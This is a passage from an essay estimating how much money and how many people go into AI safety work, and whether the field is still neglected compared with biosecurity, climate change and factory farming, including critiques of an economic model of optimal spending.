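The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, and nobody has published how much each gave. Adding the full sum to a total for government funding would therefore count some philanthropic and company money twice.

Other governments appear to spend less on this work. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is working with two federal research agencies on AI Forge, a programme that offers awards of about $1.5 million each for university research on interpretability, control and robustness. McAleese counted 50 people at the European AI Office. At $100,000 each, their salaries would total about $5 million a year. Before Britain's October announcement, governments were probably spending about $100 million a year on work that plausibly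 concerns catastrophic risk. This is a rough estimate based mostly on the British budget.

### Money that has been promised

The rise in value of Anthropic and OpenAI may bring much larger sums to AI safety. All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, assuming that each co-founder owned 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. If they kept the same stakes and the company were valued at $1 trillion, the pledges would be worth about $100 billion on paper.

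None of this is committed to AI safety. Some employees have also signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income, but it isn't legally binding, and Transformer notes that very rich people often give modestly at first. Those who give may prefer to fund malaria nets or political campaigns. Some safety organisations would also turn the money down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives to stay impartial.

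The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, already owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its giving doesn't depend on individuals keeping a promise. But it also funds medical research and other causes. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. By November it hadn't published a list of the grants.

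Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the two companies' stock market listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that spending 10% of those assets each year would come to about $40 billion across all causes. Nobody knows whether 5% is a reasonable guess for AI safety's share, but it would amount to $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give in 2026.

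### How much the field can absorb

Whether the field could use such sums depends on its absorptive capacity, which is how much new money it can spend well in a year given its staff, organisations and grantmakers. PierreChuzeville (2026) tries to estimate this with a scenario model in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, but stresses that it isn't a forecast. In the main scenario, available funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, of which the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion. About $20 billion is left unspent by the end of 2032, and the field catches up in 2033.

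A backlog is plausible, but the model's figures seem low compared with recent funding. Its baseline for 2025 is $0.22 billion, less than the $0.35 billion that Coefficient Giving alone committed that year. The $0.92 billion it counts as usable in 2028 is less than Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. A narrow definition of AI safety could explain some of this, and money committed isn't necessarily well spent. Even so, the baseline looks too low, and the model's estimate of capacity probably is too.

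Grantmaking capacity is one clear limit on how much money goes to AI safety. The funders in Manifund's bulletin have about 140 full-time equivalents working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. It has simplified approvals in response, and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions let funders give more money, but leave less time to discover that a project is a bad idea.

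Evidence from smaller funders suggests that there are more good projects than grantmakers have funded. The public database grantmaking.ai offered $1 million in its first round and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 recommended $63 million, more than twice the upper end of its own estimate, though the process also caused delays and confusion. These cases show that organisations will take the money and that reviewers like many of the proposals, but it will take years to find out how much the work achieves.

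Experienced people are harder to add than money. Dividing $1.85 billion by McAleese's 1,100 people gives about $1.7 million per person, compared with roughly $500,000 for 2025. The true number of people is probably higher, and much of the money will pay for computing or for work in later years. But the gap is large enough to suggest that funding is growing faster than the supply of people who can lead projects. Governments have a similar problem, and Berger told Smith that their safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

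All these sums are small next to total spending on AI. Large technology companies planned to spend around $660 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Best Practice AI's *How much is being invested globally in AI*, which compiled the figure from other sources. Philanthropic commitments, company safety teams and government funding together come to about $2.2 billion, or $1 for every $300 of that infrastructure spending. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance between safety and capabilities work, because many of the new data centres will serve customers rather than train more powerful models. If a tenth of the infrastructure spending supported capabilities work, the ratio would be 1 to 30.

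## The arguments over whether AI safety is still neglected

By June 2023, just over six months after ChatGPT's release, some well-informed people were saying that AI safety was no longer neglected, or soon wouldn't be, while others who knew the field equally well disagreed. Rockwell asked both sides what a non-neglected field would look like. Jackson Wagner suggested that the two sides might mean different things by "neglected". Someone who calls AI safety "non-neglected" may only mean that it is no longer automatically the best choice for everybody, including people with a big advantage in some other area. That can be true even if society as a whole still does far too little.

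### Compared with other causes

Another participant, Linch, compared AI safety with work on biological threats to humanity's survival, which Linch estimated received about $1 billion a year after adjusting for quality. If AI safety is ten times as important and tractable, the two fields would be equally neglected relative to their importance and tractability if AI safety received $10 billion a year. If it is a hundred times as important and tractable, the figure would be $100 billion. Commenters estimated AI safety spending in 2022 at around $300 million, far below both figures.

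Linch also gave a lower threshold of $1 billion, at which a talented generalist with a moderate advantage in biosecurity should choose biosecurity. This is harder to justify. If spending on the two fields were equal and returns were logarithmic, work on AI would still be worth ten times as much, so the generalist would need more than a moderate advantage. They would have to be ten times better at biosecurity, as some people probably are.

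The logarithmic rule also shows how far the comparison has moved. With AI safety ten times as important and tractable, the next AI dollar is worth this many biosecurity dollars:

at $300 million a year: 10 × 1,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 33

at $1.85 billion a year: 10 × 1,000 ÷ 1,850 ≈ 5

Nobody in the 2023 debate made the second calculation, which puts funders' total expected giving for 2026 into Linch's comparison. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the $300 million included company safety teams and some community-building, while the $1.85 billion covers only philanthropy and includes multi-year grants. Biosecurity spending has also changed. Coefficient Giving raised its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. If total biosecurity spending had doubled to $2 billion, the next AI dollar would be worth about 11 biosecurity dollars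 instead of 5.

The factor of ten is only an assumption. On the 2026 figures, with biosecurity still at $1 billion, the next dollar does more good in AI safety as long as AI safety is at least 1.85 times as important and tractable. Many people who worry about existential risk would easily accept that. The logarithmic rule also implies that a problem ten times as important should get ten times as much money, so AI safety isn't necessarily overfunded just because it now receives more than biosecurity.

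80,000 Hours instead compares the few thousand people who work on the main risks from AI with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. This gives a useful sense of scale, but it compares specialists in one field with all the staff of organisations that work on many problems.

Comparisons of spending are more mixed. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, philanthropists spent $6 billion to $10 billion on climate change in 2024 and about $400 million a year on ending factory farming. The 2026 total for AI safety is a third to a fifth of the climate figure, but more than four times the factory farming figure. A donor can no longer cite neglectedness as a reason for choosing AI safety over factory farming. AI would have to be a larger or more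 tractable problem, by a factor of about five if returns are logarithmic. For someone choosing a career, an unusual talent for one of the other causes is now a stronger reason to work on it than when AI safety had a few hundred people.

### Compared with what is needed

Wagner's own standard for when AI safety would no longer be neglected was the effort that goes into fighting climate change or maintaining American military power. Governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, perhaps tens of thousands of people would work on strategy and laws, and many more would build the necessary technology simply because it was their job. Wagner also wanted a wide range of approaches, including backups such as geoengineering for climate change, and a world at least plausibly on track to solve the problem. Another commenter said neglect would end when promising solutions were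 going to arrive in time. Eli Rose replied that this measured the chance of success, and that "neglectedness" should keep referring to resources.

By Wagner's standard, AI safety is still extremely neglected. But that standard may be too demanding, because much of the cost of dealing with climate change comes from replacing power stations, vehicles and factories, and AI safety has no comparable equipment to replace. The participants also disagreed about the size of the climate effort. Linch thought the world probably spent tens of billions of dollars a year on reducing climate risk, and at least as much on ice cream.

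McAleese suggested a much lower figure in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He thought a few thousand talented and focused people could make progress on a major technical problem, and listed projects of about that size: roughly 2,000 researchers for the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine, 3,000 for the Human Genome Project, 2,000 engineers and scientists at the ITER fusion experiment, and 3,000 researchers on site at CERN. He got these figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough at best.

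More accurate figures wouldn't settle the matter. People sequencing a genome or testing a vaccine have a clear target, whereas AI safety researchers disagree about what a solution would look like. The vaccine figure also leaves out the people whose decades of earlier research the team relied on. ITER is still under construction, so it can't show that 2,000 people are enough. McAleese himself thought it hard to choose a comparison, since the possibilities range from one person for Newton's law of gravitation to about 400,000 for the Apollo programme.

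One reader accepted that a few thousand people might be enough but thought it much worse to have too few than too many. That argument is good for a government, which can afford to waste some money on insurance, but weaker for a donor, whose extra dollar comes at the expense of another cause. If McAleese is right, the field is well short of the necessary size by his count of 1,100 but has already reached it by the estimates of a few thousand. If those higher estimates are correct, a newcomer should worry less about the size of the field and more about what its members are working on.

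### What an economic model can say

Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied economists' standard method for deciding how much a society should pay to avoid a risk to AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time extinction risk that arrives after about ten years. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head, even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

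In the baseline case the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, and zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quoted Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

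These percentages are questionable because the baseline is inconsistent with the paper's own value of life. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. On the baseline assumptions, spending all of it lowers the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model's recommended spending is still about 1.6 years' GDP over the decade, probably because the formula compares the benefit with one year's spending, although the spending lasts for ten.

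This problem does not affect the simpler argument from the value of life. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per American, and would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 is only about $5.50 per American, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by about one in two million. That is a very small reduction, but Jones assumes how effective the spending is and has no data that could show whether AI safety work achieves it.

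His formula also implies that returns barely fall until spending reaches a noticeable share of GDP, so going from $300 million to $1.85 billion makes almost no difference to the value of the next dollar. Under the logarithmic rule, the same growth cuts that value by five-sixths. The logarithmic rule seems the better guide for a donor, since funders try to support the best projects first, but nobody has measured how returns change with spending in AI safety.

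*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) used the model to argue that spending should be thousands of times higher ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). The post put global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. A target of $310 billion is about 170 times the $1.85 billion for 2026.

A commenter, Midtermist12, made a more important objection. The charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries, save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than the value Jones put on a life. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that the paper was meant to persuade policymakers, who use standard values and count only their own citizens. That is a fair defence of the paper, but a donor who could give to either cause should still use the $5,000 figure. To match it, the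 money expected for 2026 would have to save 370,000 lives on average, equivalent to lowering the risk of human extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. People who think the risk is several per cent may find this plausible, though the next dollar will do less than the average one.

### Attention and action

In the discussion Rockwell started, the researcher Carl Shulman warned that publicity might not lead to more work on AI safety. He said the field had always received more media coverage than its small number of workers would suggest. His test was whether more than a few hundred people would come to work on the problem itself, and whether governments would prioritize it over competing goals, such as racing to build more powerful AI. He was doubtful because engineered pandemics were almost as neglected after Covid as before. The Biden administration had asked Congress for a pandemic prevention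 bill much like the one effective altruists wanted, but Congress had turned it down as a low priority.

Vasco Grilo replied that the few hundred specialists might have far more influence per person than everyone else, but this didn't justify treating the rest of the world's efforts as zero. Covid may have brought more people into ordinary pandemic work, some of which also helps against the worst pandemics, and governments may respond with more money next time. Shulman answered that the wider world doesn't attempt whole categories of useful work in biosecurity and AI, and that this specialised work has its own curve of diminishing returns.

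Since then, the field has passed the first part of Shulman's test. Even the narrower counts now exceed 1,000 people, and several governments have set up institutes. The record on government priorities is much weaker. President Biden's October 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results for their most powerful models with the government before releasing them. 80,000 Hours describes this requirement as unprecedented outside biosecurity and nuclear security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government institutes have budgets and staff, but these don't show what a government will do when safety conflicts with faster AI development.

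Shulman's view and Grilo's lead to different choices. A donor who agrees with Shulman should look for work that only specialists attempt, and can mostly ignore how often AI appears in the news. If Grilo is right, specialist counts understate the effective amount of work, and the next specialist adds less. But informing regulators or the public becomes more valuable, as does an ordinary job at a regulator or ministry, which few headcounts would include.

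### Research, advocacy and newer problems

A field can receive plenty of money overall while parts of it get very little. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), one donor's account of how to choose between AI charities, judged policy and advocacy on existential risk to be much more neglected than technical research. In 2026 some campaigners advised donors to stop funding research and fund lobbying instead. They said the AI industry had spent more than $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the biggest AI safety group able to lobby without limit had spent $310,000. They also reviewed 158 of Coefficient Giving's AI grants from 2025 and found only three for policy work.

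The grant count was wrong because it relied on a search for the word "policy" and missed several grants of more than $1 million, including ones to the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. McAleese's headcount also has nearly as many people in non-technical work as in technical research. The campaigners accepted the correction but noted that the missing recipients all seemed to be charities, which American law bars from election campaigns and allows to lobby only to a limited extent. So the evidence supports the narrower claim that political campaigning gets little money, but doesn't show that governance research is also short of money. Charities and campaign groups also overlap, since some charities, such as PauseAI US, campaign publicly and are short of money too.

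The lobbying comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets one organisation against an entire industry, which lobbies on every AI issue it cares about. Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, also shows that the safety side has more money than the $310,000 figure implies. But the gap is probably still large. Private foundations face strict rules on political giving, and large funders worry about their reputations, so individual donors have an unusual opportunity here. However, they can't deduct gifts to lobbying groups from their taxes. An American with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax under the 2026 rules. For the same personal cost, the donor could give about $659,000 to a lobbying group, so each dollar given there has to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the charitable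 gift.

Low spending on advocacy doesn't mean that advocacy works. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* favours a campaign to pause frontier AI development because every other plan looks worse, though it expects the campaign to fail. A successful pause might also do harm. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* noted that even a law passed democratically after careful lobbying could be a mistake, if the AI it restricted would never have become dangerous and would have helped medical researchers. Donors therefore need to decide which policies are good before they treat the shortage of lobbying money as a reason to give.

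Other parts of the field have hardly any people. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, but that the number is in the tens for many other risks from AI. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urged effective altruists to expand beyond traditional AI safety into neglected areas such as the welfare of AI systems, their character and their power to persuade.

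*Where I Am Donating in 2025* gives a numerical argument of this kind for work on making AI good for animals. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human wishes will not treat animals well. Work on this problem gets far less than 20% as much money as AI safety, so the next dollar may do more good there. The argument assumes that the two problems are about equally serious and tractable. It also applies the logarithmic rule to spending close to zero, where the rule is least reliable. The donor gave to AI advocacy instead, partly because the donor's preferred projects there seemed at least as neglected. The argument may be more useful to a researcher already suited to the subject, since one good person can make a visible difference to a field of twenty.

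### Money or people

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, AI safety lacks people more than money, and someone who could either lead a project or earn money to donate should usually lead the project. This applies most to experienced people. Coefficient Giving is looking for would-be founders, particularly among staff at frontier AI companies, and encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries.

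Further donations can still be useful. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, which leaves room for donors with different priorities. It says organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years. A donor who expects a lot of new wealth from AI companies therefore has a reason to give before it arrives.

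In advocacy, unlike in research, the shortage may be of jobs rather than talent. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience said in 2026 that they had seen only one or two suitable openings in AI safety in the previous six to twelve months. One person's job search is weak evidence, but it fits the claim that campaigning groups lack money to hire.

### Work that companies would do anyway

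Company safety teams complicate all of these comparisons, because companies would do some of the work anyway to improve their products. Such work makes a topic more crowded whatever the motive. A donor adds little by paying a university to solve a problem that a company is about to solve.

Whether the AI safety movement deserves credit for such work is a separate question. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* accepted that the movement had been right about the pace of AI progress, but called its effect on the risk "a different debate". If companies would have developed the same methods without the movement, it has achieved less than it appears to have, and funding more of the same work may also be less valuable than it appears.

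Commercial motives are unlikely to lead companies to fund every kind of safety work. 80,000 Hours argues that companies are under pressure to move quickly and don't bear all the harm from the risks they create. They have less reason to study failures that would appear only in much more powerful systems, or to publish results that might delay a product. Donors can therefore do more by funding independent testing and research with no near-term commercial use than by funding work that would also improve companies' next products. A person's impact in a company safety job likewise depends on what the team would do if the post stayed empty. If the company would quickly hire someone almost as good, the size of its safety team is a poor guide to how much difference one more applicant would make.
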